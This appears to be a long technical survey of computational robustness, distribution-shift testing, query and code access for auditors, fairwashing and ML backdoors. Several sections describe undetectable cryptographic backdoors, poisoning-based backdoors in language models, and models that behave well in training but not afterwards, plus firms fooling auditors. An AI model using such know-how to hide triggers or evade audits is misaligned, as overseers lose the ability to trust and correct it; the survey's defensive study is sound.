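The classifier h may output a warning symbol instead of a label. An attacker who changes x to x′ wins if x′ is within distance b of x and h gives x′ a label other than y. If x′ = x, the attacker wins whenever h outputs anything but y, so a warning on an unchanged input counts as an error.

A classifier has computational risk at most R if every polynomial-size attacker wins with probability at most R plus a negligible amount. An attacker who changes nothing wins at the classifier's ordinary error rate, so R cannot be lower than that.

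The rule compares h(x′) with the label of the original x. Other researchers require h to be wrong about x′ itself. The two rules agree for natural images, because small changes do not alter what a picture shows. Comparing with the original label is more practical because the challenger already knows y and can check a win efficiently. Anyone who claims to have broken a classifier can therefore prove it by playing the game.

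### A task that only unbounded attackers can break

Garg and colleagues used digital signatures to build a task in which an attack's success depends on the attacker's computing power. The holder of a secret key can attach a short signature to a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Without the secret key, no efficient attacker can produce a valid signature for a new message.

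The construction starts with any classifier that is accurate but easy to fool. For example, it might be wrong on 1% of ordinary inputs, but small changes could make it wrong on 90%. In the new task, each input consists of an old input x, a signature on x, and the public key for checking the signature. The new classifier outputs the old classifier's label if the signature is valid and a warning if it is not.

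An attacker gains nothing by changing only the signature, because the old classifier still sees the same x. Changing x to x′ requires a valid signature on x′, which an efficient attacker cannot forge, so efficient attackers win in about 1% of cases. An unbounded attacker can find an x′ that fools the old classifier, then search through the possible signatures until one passes, and wins in 90% of cases.

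The public key has to be part of the input because a learner normally receives only examples. Each example has its own key, so an attacker might substitute their own key and use it to sign x′. To prevent this, Garg and colleagues store the key in an error-correcting code, which recovers the original key unless a fixed fraction of the stored bits change. Swapping keys would therefore take more changes than the attacker is allowed. Efficient attackers fail even if they may change a constant fraction of the input, whereas an unbounded attacker needs only the changes that fool the old classifier plus the few bits of a signature.

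Garg and colleagues also built a version without warnings, for systems such as traffic-sign readers that always have to decide. Inputs with label 1 carry many copies of a valid signature, and inputs with label 0 carry many copies of an invalid one. The classifier outputs 1 if any copy is valid. An efficient attacker cannot forge a signature to turn a 0 into a 1, and cannot change enough of the input to spoil every copy and turn a 1 into a 0. An unbounded attacker can forge one signature and fool the classifier on every input with label 0, which is half of all inputs.

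The construction protects a classifier by authenticating its inputs with signatures, which ordinary photographs do not have. The underlying classifier is as easy to fool as before. Garg and colleagues leave open whether computational robustness is possible for natural problems such as image classification.

### Why the gap requires hard problems

They also proved a converse. Suppose unbounded attackers fool some classifier with probability at least β, while efficient attackers fool it with probability at most α, and β is noticeably larger than α. If efficient programs can also draw examples and check distances, then NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, contains problems that are hard on average.

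The proof turns the attacker's task into a puzzle. For a randomly drawn example (x, y), the conditions "x′ is within distance b of x" and "h(x′) ≠ y" can be written as a logical formula whose unknowns are the bits of x′. The formula has a solution with probability at least β, but an efficient algorithm finds one with probability at most α. The proof then combines many such formulas into one puzzle, which requires solving a fraction of them halfway between α and β. This puzzle almost always has a solution, but efficient algorithms fail on it noticeably often. Requiring solutions to many such puzzles at once makes their chance of success negligible.

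If P = NP, an efficient attacker who knows the classifier can find an adversarial example whenever one exists. The signatures require exponentially hard one-way functions, but a gap between attackers is known to imply only average-case hardness. A one-way function would provide hard puzzles together with their solutions, whereas this average-case hardness comes from formulas whose solutions are unknown even to whoever generates them. Garg and colleagues list this as an open question.

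### Where efficient attackers always succeed

For some input distributions, limiting the attacker's computing power does not protect the classifier. *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2019) proves this for product distributions, in which the coordinates of an input are independent. If inputs have n coordinates and the classifier has some constant error rate, a polynomial-time attacker can find adversarial examples by changing only on the order of √n coordinates. The attacker needs only to query the classifier.

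Such examples exist because, in high dimensions, almost every input is close to any set of reasonable size. For example, a classifier on strings of 10,000 fair bits might be wrong on the 1% of strings with the most ones, which have about 5,117 or more. A typical string has about 5,000 ones, so changing about 117 zeros to ones, just over 1% of the bits, produces an error. The attack is obvious in this case, but the theorem shows that an efficient attack also exists when the errors form a much less regular set.

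This is consistent with the result about signatures, where the coordinates of the inputs are not independent because a signature depends on the message and the key. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are not independent either. Distance in the theorem is also the number of changed coordinates (Hamming distance), while many attacks on images change every pixel by a tiny amount. Neither theorem therefore shows what efficient attackers can do to image classifiers.

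### When hardness works against the defender

The learner has limited computing power too. In *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2019) constructed two tasks in which relatively few examples are enough to identify a robust classifier, but no efficient learner can find one. An efficient learner can still find a simple linear classifier that is accurate but not robust. The proof for one task covers all algorithms that learn from estimated averages over the data, while the proof for the other covers all efficient algorithms but relies on a cryptographic assumption.

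*Adversarial Examples and Metrics* (Döttling, Grosse and colleagues, 2020) describes a simple version of the idea. A pseudorandom function with a secret key determines the label of each string x. Each input consists of x, encoded with an error-correcting code, followed by the label as one extra bit. A classifier that reads the last bit is always right on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can fool it by flipping that bit. A robust classifier has to work out the label from x. Someone who knows the key can do this easily, but no efficient learner can do it from examples alone.

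Garg and colleagues combined this kind of task with their signatures. In the resulting task, unbounded attackers can almost always fool any classifier that an efficient learner produces, but some classifier withstands efficient attackers. A dishonest trainer can also use computational hardness to hide a backdoor in a model.

Döttling and colleagues studied a different obstacle, which arises when the defender does not know how the attacker will measure distance. A photograph looks much the same to a person after a slight rotation, a small shift or a change to a few pixels, but no single standard distance treats all these changes as small. A defence against one kind of change may fail against another.

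In a simplified example, each input consists of three encryptions of its label under three different keys. The attacker may change one of them, and the distance measure determines which. A classifier that stores all three keys can decrypt all three encryptions and take a majority vote. But suppose the keys are so large that the classifier has room for only one. If the learner knows which encryptions the attacker cannot change, it stores the key to one of those, and the classifier is always right. If the attacker can choose the distance measure after training, they can replace the one encryption that the classifier can read with an encryption of the opposite label, perhaps copied from another input.

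The full theorem uses n encryptions. If the learner knows the distance measure in advance, a model of some size ℓ is enough for robustness, but an attacker who chooses the measure later can fool any efficient classifier whose model is smaller than nℓ/2. For n = 10,000, an efficient classifier that is robust to every possible measure needs a model at least 5,000 times as large as ℓ.

### Refusing to classify unfamiliar inputs

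Attackers can also make large changes to an input. People who post explicit images, for example, often get past automatic filters with obvious distortions such as a large coloured rectangle. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, therefore dropped the limit on changes and allowed any test inputs. No classifier can be accurate on arbitrary inputs, since an attacker who finds a single error can submit it a thousand times. Their classifier may abstain, and it uses the whole batch of unlabelled test inputs to choose where.

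They assume that the true labelling rule f belongs to a known class C and stays the same between training and testing. Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Choose a rule h in C that fits the training data.
2. Look for another rule c in C that agrees with h on every training input but disagrees with it on more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, counting only those not yet rejected.
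3. If there is one, reject every input on which c and h disagree, and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

Each round rejects more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. When the algorithm stops, the inputs that h misclassifies and the algorithm has not rejected make up at most a fraction ε of the test inputs. If they made up more, f would qualify as c, because f also agrees with h on the training data, and the algorithm would not have stopped. The algorithm never rejects a training input, so with enough data it rejects few new inputs from the training distribution.

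The check "c and h disagree on x" is a distinguisher. It outputs 1 on many test inputs and on no training inputs, and the algorithm rejects every input it flags. A variant called URejectron uses disagreements between any two rules in C and needs no labels. Comparing two rules can catch an attack that a single rule may miss. Suppose the rules are straight lines and the attacker places a dense cluster of inputs close to the training data. There may be no line that separates the cluster from the training data, but two lines that both fit the training data can still disagree on the cluster.

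The guarantee holds even against an attacker with unlimited computing power who sees h and the training data before choosing the test inputs. The defender needs only a limited class of tests because the true rule belongs to C.

The guarantee requires a lot of data. With n training and n test inputs, the error and rejection rates are on the order of √(d/n), ignoring logarithmic factors, and for some classes no algorithm can do better. Here d is the VC dimension of C, the size of the largest set of inputs to which rules in C can give every pattern of labels. For d = 10 and n = 100,000, the bound is about 6% once constants and logarithmic factors are included. Without an attacker, the error rate would be on the order of d/n.

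Goldwasser and colleagues tried a simple version on handwritten letters. They trained a classifier on 56,000 images of eight lower-case letters, found one image of each letter that it misread, and made 3,000 nearly identical copies of each by changing a single pixel slightly. The copies made up half the test set. SelectiveNet, a leading method that decides separately for each image whether to abstain, misclassified 77% of the images it accepted. A classifier trained to tell test images from training images could reject most of the copies, because so many near-duplicates stood out as a group.

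The method may abstain on nearly every test input if the inputs look nothing like the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using it where one group of people would face far more rejections than another, and recommend collecting more representative data instead.

### From rejecting inputs to testing for shift

The attacker's batch of inputs is an extreme case of distribution shift, where a model is applied to a different population from the one it was trained on. Universal adaptability covers only the shifts that the test class captures, but it needs no data from the new population. Newer work allows any shift in the inputs and uses unlabelled data from the new population to decide whether to trust the model.

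In testable learning with distribution shift, which Klivans and co-authors introduced in 2024, the learner either outputs a classifier with small error on the test distribution or rejects the whole test set. It must accept if the training and test distributions are the same. A finer-grained learner can instead reject individual inputs. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proves that an efficient learner of either kind can be converted into an efficient learner of the other, if the original learner works for every training distribution.

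Their proof treats a learner that rejects as a distinguisher. The learner would almost always accept a set of m inputs from the training distribution, so rejecting the test set noticeably often means that it can tell the two distributions apart from m inputs. The hybrid argument turns it into a test of a single input with an advantage on the order of 1/m. By sending inputs through a long sequence of such weak tests, the algorithm divides them into three kinds of region:

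- Where nearly all the inputs come from the test distribution, it abstains.
- Where nearly all come from the training distribution, it can output any label, since few test inputs land there.
- Where the learner accepts, it uses the learner's classifier.

The equivalence also shows that testing for shift is hard. A halfspace is a rule that compares a weighted sum of features with a threshold. An efficient learner that handled halfspaces under every training distribution would also solve the problem of learning rules of the form "A and B, or C and D, or …", which has been open for decades. Assumptions about the training distribution can avoid this difficulty, and for halfspaces, letting the learner ask for the labels of inputs it chooses can also avoid it.

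*Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) assumes a simple, fixed training distribution. Its algorithm repeatedly looks for a low-degree polynomial that is much larger on test inputs than on training inputs, and rejects the inputs where it is large. For rules of the form "A and B, or C and D" with s terms over d random bits, this reduced the running time from roughly d^(√s) to d^(O(log² s)).

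They also explain why full indistinguishability would be too strict. Suppose training inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and test inputs between 0 and 1. Checking whether x is positive distinguishes the two with an advantage of 1/2, even though the training data cover every test input well. Their algorithm therefore compares the ratio of each input's frequency in the two data sets and rejects only inputs that are far more common in the test data than in the training data. In this example, no input is more than twice as common.

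In November 2026, Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, connected this work with multiaccuracy. For a class F of rules, he defined the shift multiaccuracy error of a classifier h as

max over f in F of (Pr[h(x) ≠ f(x)] on test inputs − Pr[y ≠ f(x)] on training data)

If this error is small, h disagrees with each rule f on test inputs at most slightly more often than f is wrong on the training data. The definition uses no test labels, so a learner can estimate the error and try to reduce it. When the two distributions are the same and F contains the opposite of each of its rules, the definition reduces to multiaccuracy.

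The test error of h is at most its shift multiaccuracy error plus λ, the lowest sum of training and test error that any single rule in F achieves. Earlier guarantees also added the lowest training error in F. If there is no shift and the best rule is wrong 5% of the time, λ is 10%, so the earlier guarantees limit test error to 15% and the new one limits it to 10%, plus a small tolerance in each case.

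Stavropoulos also showed that this kind of learning can be done by combining an ordinary learner with a check for whether any function in F has a noticeably different average on the training and test inputs. Conversely, any learner of this kind can perform the check. The check tests for indistinguishability, with F as the test class and the training inputs as the reference distribution.

### Searching and distinguishing

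In Garg and colleagues' game, no distribution has that role. The attacker receives one input and searches for another, which need not resemble a sample from any distribution. There may be many winning answers or none. *A cryptographic approach to black box adversarial machine learning* (2019) also defines security as the requirement that no algorithm can find a solution within given resource limits.

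One can still turn the attacker's search into a distinguishing game, but only with a very demanding reference, here the true labelling rule. Suppose a box answers queries using either the classifier h or the true rule, and a test must tell which. The test draws an example (x, y), runs the attacker against h to get x′, submits x′ to the box, and outputs 1 if the answer differs from y and 0 otherwise. If small changes never alter the true label, the true rule always answers y, so the test outputs 0. If the box contains h, and h always gives a label, the test outputs 1 exactly when the attacker wins. An attacker who wins with probability s therefore gives a test with advantage s, so a classifier that is indistinguishable from the true rule in this sense is also robust.

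Defining robustness this way requires a true rule that can label every altered input, whereas an auditor of predictions needs only recorded outcomes. It also lets the test choose its inputs, which ordinary outcome indistinguishability does not. If a classifier is wrong on one input in 10,000, a test that receives random inputs has an advantage of at most 0.0001. But if nearly every input is close to an error that an efficient attacker can find, the attacker nearly always succeeds. A small average error, even within many groups, is therefore little evidence of robustness.

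The audit-and-update method fails for the same reason. It ends only because each correction noticeably lowers the average squared error. An adversarial example may represent a tiny share of the population, so correcting it barely changes the average, and an attacker may have an almost endless supply of others. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) and *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) report that adaptive attacks broke or seriously weakened many published defences of language models that had looked strong against fixed attacks.

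A robustness claim must still specify a class of opponents, their access and a tolerance, and a proof can still turn a successful attacker into an algorithm for a hard problem. The claim must also specify a distance measure and a budget, unless the classifier may abstain. The tolerance needs as much care as in calibration, because with a computational risk of 1%, an attacker given 100 independent examples may well succeed on at least one.

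| Claim | Reference | Opponents or tests | Access | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case robustness | The correct label of the original input | All attackers within the distance budget | Unlimited | A maximum risk |
| Computational robustness (Garg and colleagues) | The correct label of the original input | Efficient attackers within the distance budget | Queries to the classifier and fresh examples | A maximum risk, at least the ordinary error rate, plus a negligible amount |
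| Selective classification (Goldwasser and colleagues) | Training inputs | Disagreements between rules in C; the attacker is unbounded | The defender sees the batch of test inputs; the attacker sees the classifier and training data | ε for errors on test inputs and for rejections of ordinary ones |
| Testable learning with distribution shift (Stavropoulos) | Training inputs | Functions in F | Labelled training data and unlabelled test inputs | ε for shift multiaccuracy error |

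## What can an auditor learn from records, queries and code?

Most of the tests so far have used only recorded cases. Dwork and colleagues asked what changes when a test can also use the predictor. In their example, a medical board audits a program that estimates patients' chances of surviving five years under a given treatment. The board receives patients' files with outcomes that are either real or drawn from the program's probabilities, and tries to tell which kind it has. The table shows what else the board may see at each of four levels of access, and how large a predictor must be to pass every test.

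| Access | What the board receives | Tests | Size of a predictor that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Files and outcomes | Size s | On the order of s/ε² |
| Sample | Also the prediction for each patient in the files | Size s | On the order of s/ε² |
| Oracle | Also the predictions for any patients it asks about, real or invented | Size s, with at most q queries | s · q^(O(1/ε²)) |
| Code | Also the program's full implementation, n bits long | Size (d + n)ᵏ, for files of d bits and a fixed k | d^(2^(O(1/ε²))) |

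A query gives the board a prediction but no new outcome. The board can ask what the program predicts for a patient ten years younger, but no record shows whether that invented patient would have survived. Queries can still reveal groups of real patients that the board may have no other way to identify. Suppose the board changes an irrelevant detail in every file, such as the file number, and the prediction changes for a fifth of the patients. If the average prediction for these patients is 0.5 but 70% of them survive, the test "the prediction changes and the patient survives" has an advantage of 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04.

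### Why queries and code make predictors larger

None of the four bounds depends on how complicated Nature's probabilities are. They all come from the audit-and-update method. When tests can query the predictor, which is still being built, Dwork and colleagues avoid circularity by letting the tests in each round query the current version. The earlier limit on the number of updates, on the order of 1/ε², still applies.

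Each update adds more to the predictor when tests make queries. A correction for a test without queries adds two runs of the test. If the test makes q queries, the corrected predictor has to answer them using the previous version, so it contains at least q copies of that version and its size grows by a factor of at least q in each round. For ε = 0.1 and a first predictor that assigns 1/2 to everyone, there can be 25 rounds. The final predictor is then about 50 times as large as a test if the tests make no queries, but with ten queries per test the bound on its size is at least 10²⁵ times the size of a test.

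Tests with access to the predictor's code grow along with the predictor, because they have more code to read. If a test's size is the square of the length of what it reads, each correction roughly squares the size of the predictor. A predictor that starts at size 100 could reach about 10²⁰⁴⁸ after ten corrections.

### How simple tests can force a complex predictor

These are upper bounds, so a better method might produce smaller predictors. Dwork and colleagues proved that, if either of two unproved assumptions holds, no method can always produce smaller ones for oracle access. In their proof, a test uses the predictor's answers to easier problems to check its answers to harder ones.

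One such problem is counting cliques. A k-clique is a set of k points in a network that are all connected to each other, such as k people who all know one another. To count the 10-cliques, one can ask how many 9-cliques there are among each person's acquaintances, add up the answers, and divide by ten. The division is needed because each 10-clique is counted once for each of its members. In a network of 1,000 people, this method takes 1,000 questions, whereas checking every set of ten people would take about 2.6 × 10²³ checks.

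Suppose each individual is a network, and the outcome depends on how many cliques of a certain size it contains, where the size differs between parts of the population. The test for triangles (3-cliques) counts them directly. The test for 4-cliques queries the predictor about triangles and uses the answers to check the outcome. The test for 5-cliques queries it about 4-cliques, and so on. Passing each test makes the predictor's answers reliable enough for the next one. All the tests are fast, but a predictor that passes them all has to be able to count the largest cliques without help.

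A predictor can pass a test and still be wrong about a few networks, and a test with 1,000 questions may well include one of them. To handle this, Dwork and colleagues use Goldreich and Rothblum's method for computing the correct count for any network from answers about random networks, even if some of those answers are wrong. They also convert each count into a yes-or-no outcome that is just as hard to compute.

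The theorem assumes that counting k-cliques in a network of n points takes time that grows at least as fast as n^(αk) for some constant α > 0, even for randomised algorithms. Dwork and colleagues considered this plausible in 2020, but Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted its main support, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, with a machine-checked proof. If the assumption holds, there is a Nature that is easy to simulate, and a set of tests that take about d³ steps on networks of d points, such that no predictor much faster than d^(αk) passes them all with tolerance 1/(100k). If α were 1/2, then for k = 20 and networks of 1,000 points, each test would take about 10⁹ steps and a predictor that passed them all would take about 10³⁰.

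In cryptography, an imitation usually needs to be only somewhat more complex than the tests it must fool, no matter how complex the original is. Here, though, fooling the tests is almost as hard as computing p*, if the known algorithms for counting cliques are the best possible.

The other assumption is much milder. It states that BPP, the class of problems that randomised algorithms can solve in polynomial time, differs from PSPACE, the class of problems that algorithms can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. If the two were equal, randomised algorithms could efficiently solve every problem in NP. If they differ, there is a Nature for which no polynomial-time predictor passes a certain polynomial-size set of polynomial-time tests. But this Nature can take exponential time to simulate, and the tolerance has to shrink as the inputs get longer. The result therefore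 applies less directly to real audits, since detecting an advantage of ε can take on the order of 1/ε² records, which grows as the tolerance shrinks.

### The argument for query access

Dwork and colleagues regard their lower bound as the first scientific grounds for the political demand that auditors be able to query prediction algorithms as well as read their past predictions. A predictor of size about s/ε² can pass every test of size s that uses only records. But if the outcomes depend on large enough cliques, a predictor of that size cannot count the cliques, and some fast test with queries can detect the failure. A company could therefore pass every feasible audit of its records with a model that would fail an audit with queries.

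This shows that queries can make a very large difference, but not that they do for hospitals or banks. Nothing suggests that hard cases of predicting cancer survival can be broken down into easier ones the way problems about cliques can. The tests in the proof also rely on a known rule for the outcomes, while a medical board would have to work out for itself which queries are useful.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) reaches the same recommendation without complexity theory. It compares access to a system's training data, its training procedure, its architecture and the finished model. The same data, procedure or architecture can produce models that behave very differently, so only access to the finished model gives firm evidence about the system people will face. Queries are the weakest form of such access, but they expose few trade secrets, work the same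 way for every kind of model, and let an auditor test situations that have not yet arisen. New York City's audits of hiring software rely by default on historical data, which cannot cover such situations.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that queries are not enough, because there are far too many possible inputs to try and an auditor can easily miss rare failures. With the model's weights, an auditor can search for failures more efficiently, study how the model reaches its outputs, and retrain it slightly to look for dormant abilities. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. The four levels of access leave out this information because they concern only the finished predictor. To protect the developer, an auditor could run any analysis through an interface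 that does not allow copying the weights.

Cen and Alur agree with Casper and colleagues that some audits need more than queries. The two papers differ more sharply over whether an auditor can trust a system's answers. Cen and Alur expect those answers to match the system's behaviour in practice, while Casper and colleagues warn that developers who know the tests can change the model's outputs on them without fixing the underlying problem.

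### Companies that expect the audit

Dwork and colleagues' definition assumes that the records are a random sample and that the queries reach the real predictor. A company with something to hide can violate both.

*Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) shows that a company that chooses the records for its own audit can put together a sample that looks representative and meets a fairness requirement, even though the full data violate it. The sample has to be indistinguishable from an honest one to the auditor's checks for representativeness, which are the distinguishers. The paper found that a larger sample is the most effective way to limit manipulation. It also advises auditors not to let companies choose the sample freely, and to keep the right to see the full data or request more.

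Queries have a similar weakness. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) considers a platform that gives the auditor a special interface and knows both the queries and the fairness measure. If the platform's real model is unfair, it can answer the auditor from a different, fair model. An auditor who sees only this interface cannot detect the switch and ends up certifying the fair model instead of the real one. Even imperfect data from a second source can expose the switch. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) studies platforms that change their answers on the audited inputs, and proposes that auditors use what they already know about the task.

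*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) describes another approach, in which the platform must always give the same answer to the same query and the auditor knows what class of models the platform uses. Each answer leaves fewer models in that class consistent with all the answers so far. The platform could switch to any of the remaining models without contradicting itself, so the auditor chooses queries to narrow the range of fairness scores among them.

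How well this works depends on the class. If the model accepts everyone above some cutoff on a 100-point scale, an auditor can find the cutoff with about seven well-chosen queries and then work out every other decision. If the class contains every possible rule, a platform that has answered 1,000 queries about a population of a million can still treat the other 999,000 people as it likes.

*Fairness Auditing* (2026) proves lower bounds on how much a company with unlimited computing power can change its model after an audit with a limited number of queries. The bounds depend on the number of queries, how unequal the groups are in size, and the fairness tolerance. More queries and a tighter tolerance reduce how much the company can manipulate its model, but do not prevent manipulation entirely.

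Auditors can also hide their queries. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) uses private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for reading database entries without revealing which ones. The platform supplies answers for a large set of candidate inputs, and the auditor secretly reads some of them. This prevents the easiest manipulation, correcting only the audited answers. But the platform knows the candidate set and can treat everyone in it fairly, so the audit may reveal little about anyone else if the set is unrepresentative. The paper also suggests a stronger protocol, in which the platform commits to one model and the auditor evaluates it on private inputs.

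The argument for query access therefore also requires some assurance that the answers come from the model the company actually uses. An auditor with the code can run it without relying on the company's answers, but still has to check that the company deploys the same code.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

An auditor who has the code may still not understand it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that, under cryptographic assumptions, a model can contain a backdoor, a hidden way to control its output on certain inputs, that no efficient inspection can find. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, also under cryptographic assumptions, that for some language models no efficient external filter can reliably separate harmful prompts or outputs from harmless ones.

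Goldwasser and colleagues propose removing backdoors without looking for them. Their idea comes from a 1980s technique for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers that wrap around at some maximum, and it gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, a user can choose a random number u, use the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then use it again to add the two results. All three steps are correct about 61% of the time (0.85³ ≈ 0.61). Repeating this with new values of u and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, even if the program always gets x + y itself wrong.

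A similar method works for models that predict a number when the true relation is close to linear. To get a prediction for an input x*, the defender picks two random points that lie on a straight line with x*, queries the model at both, and extends the line through the two answers to x*. The defender repeats this and takes the median of the results. An attacker can corrupt the model at x* and everywhere near it, but cannot corrupt many inputs overall without lowering the model's average accuracy. Each of the two points, taken by itself, is equally likely to be anywhere in the input space, so it rarely lands where the model is corrupt. Randomised smoothing, a common defence against adversarial examples, queries the model only near x*, so it fails against such an attacker.

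The defender needs no labelled data, and the number of queries does not grow with the number of features n. Training a new linear model takes on the order of n labelled examples. But the random points tend to be far from x*, so small errors grow when the defender extends the line to x*. To guarantee a prediction within δ, the supplied model must be accurate to within δ/(20n) on nearly all inputs. With 100 features, a guarantee of ±1 requires an accuracy of ±0.0005. If the noise in the true labels is random and independent, a refined method reduces this loss of accuracy somewhat and removes any systematic bias. For polynomials of degree d, the defender uses d + 1 points on the line, and the loss of accuracy can grow as fast as (nd²)ᵈ.

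Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a way to clean a whole model whose inputs are strings of bits. It applies when the true rule is close to a weighted sum of parities and none of the nonzero weights is small. A parity depends on whether the number of ones among certain bits is odd or even. Shallow decision trees are one example of such a rule. The defender queries the supplied model to find out which parities matter, then estimates their weights from trusted data. If the supplied model is accurate enough, the list of parities is the same with or without a backdoor, so nothing the attacker chose carries over to the new model.

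Security here again means that two sources are hard to tell apart. The cleaned model must have nearly the same distribution as a model from a source the defender trusts. For the parity method, even the statistical distance between the two distributions is negligible.

These methods don't depend on how the attacker built the model, but the model must be accurate on average, which the defender can check with random labelled examples. The defender must also assume that the inputs are evenly distributed over a known set and that the true labels are close to a linear, polynomial or parity-based rule. Some assumption about the population is unavoidable, because for arbitrary populations, queries to even an honest model are little more useful than random labelled examples, and the defender might as well train a new model. Few real prediction tasks have evenly distributed inputs, and Goldwasser and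 colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that the approach could work in practice.

### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

Another option is to leave the backdoor in place and watch for inputs that activate it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game over a class of yes-or-no functions:

1. An attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a function f from the class.
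2. A referee draws a trigger x* at random from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses another function f* from the class that differs from f at x*, but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each with probability 1/2, and must say which.

This is a distinguishing game with code access, because the defender sees a full description of the function. Defence is possible because the trigger is random. If attackers knew the trigger before choosing f, they could choose an f that already made an exception for it and create f* by removing that exception. The defender could not tell which function was the original.

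With unlimited computing power, the best defender fails with probability on the order of ε times the VC dimension, where ε is the fraction of inputs the backdoor affects and the VC dimension is the measure of a class's complexity that also appeared in the guarantee for Rejectron. If the VC dimension is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in a million, the defender fails in on the order of one game in 1,000. The defender trains new models on small samples labelled by the suspect function, and raises the alarm if most of them label the input in question differently from that function. Each sample has fewer than 1/(5ε) examples, or 200,000 in this case, so it has at most a one-in-five chance of containing an affected input.

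The same strategy is efficient for any class that an efficient algorithm can learn. But Christiano and colleagues also proved that, for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, no efficient defender does noticeably better than a coin toss. This result assumes that one-way functions exist and that an efficient algorithm can obfuscate programs so that no efficient observer can tell apart the obfuscated versions of two programs with the same behaviour.

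Defence can also be easier than learning. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about an input until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. If f and f* are trees of limited size that differ on very few inputs, at least one of them must need many questions to classify the trigger. Random inputs rarely need that many. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, fewer than one in a million random bit strings reach a leaf 30 or more questions deep. The defender can therefore flag any input that reaches an unusually deep leaf. This check takes no longer than evaluating the tree once. It relies on seeing how the function computes its answer, so here the code helps more than queries would.

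Christiano and colleagues assume less about the population than Goldwasser and colleagues, since they let the attacker choose it. But their attacker must use a random trigger, while the attacker in Goldwasser and colleagues' model can target any input. Christiano and colleagues study backdoors partly as an analogy for AI systems that cooperate during training but not afterwards, though they note that nothing in ordinary training corresponds to a randomly chosen trigger. A defender examining such an AI system would also have the training data and a record of the training process, which might help even if the model is hard to read.

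### Backdoors that enter through training data

How a backdoor got into a model also affects whether a defender can work out its rule. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels of its training examples, which they use to teach it a secret rule for recognising triggers. Kaneko points out that a training procedure that succeeds at this is a learning algorithm for the rule, so training cannot install a rule that no efficient algorithm can learn. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure and recover the rule about as accurately as the model learned it.

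Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two kinds of secret rule about lists of 16 numbers. One depended on the number in a single position, and the other on a weighted combination of all 16. With 10,000 example triggers, the attacked models applied the single-position rule to new inputs with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender recovered it with 85–93% accuracy. For the combination rule, both stayed close to 50%, which is chance. The attacked models had partly memorised their training examples but had not learned the rule. For three earlier attacks that use sentence structure, writing style or word statistics as triggers, the attacker's and defender's accuracies differed by at most two percentage points.

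The result requires that the auditor has the model's weights and everything else the model uses when running, and knows the training procedure except for the secret rule. The poisoned examples must also come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the backdoor is meant to work. The result does not cover attackers who edit the weights directly, tamper with the randomness used in training, or choose training inputs to suit a secret key. The known cryptographic backdoors rely on methods like these, so the result does not contradict them.

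The defender also needs representative, correctly labelled examples of triggers, and an auditor who has just received a suspect model usually has none. In another experiment, the trigger was a set of phrases that all had to appear in the text. Kaneko used an existing search method to propose likely triggers and labelled them by how the model responded. This recovered rules with up to eight phrases, but rules with three or more generally took more examples than they would have with correct labels. With ten phrases, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples.

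## Can a predictor pass every test and still be wrong?

A predictor that passes every test in a class may still give every individual the wrong probability. Its builder may know nothing about the process it predicts. A second predictor may pass the same tests while giving different probabilities to a large part of the population.

### Fixed outcomes that look random

If half of all patients are certain to survive and the rest certain to die, but no test in the class can tell the two groups apart, a predictor that gives everyone a 1/2 chance of survival satisfies outcome indistinguishability (OI), even though every prediction is off by 0.5. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that their method can learn an incorrect model whose errors no efficient inspection can detect. This is pseudorandomness in reverse, since the tests cannot distinguish a simple random model from a world that may follow complicated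 deterministic laws.

Outcomes alone do not reveal whether Nature's probabilities p* lie strictly between 0 and 1. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, illustrate this with two worlds. In one, the probability of rain is 1/2 every day. In the other, God picked the rainy days at random before the start of time, so the probability is 1 on those days and 0 on the rest. Weather records look the same in both. If outcomes began to follow the predictor's probabilities instead of p*, no test in the class would detect the change, so an observer who can run only those tests has no evidence for demanding different probabilities.

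Measuring accuracy does not distinguish the two worlds either, because a forecast of 1/2 has an expected squared error of 0.25 in both. Gopalan and Hu note that a large error may mean that Nature is random, or that it is deterministic but too complex for the predictors under consideration.

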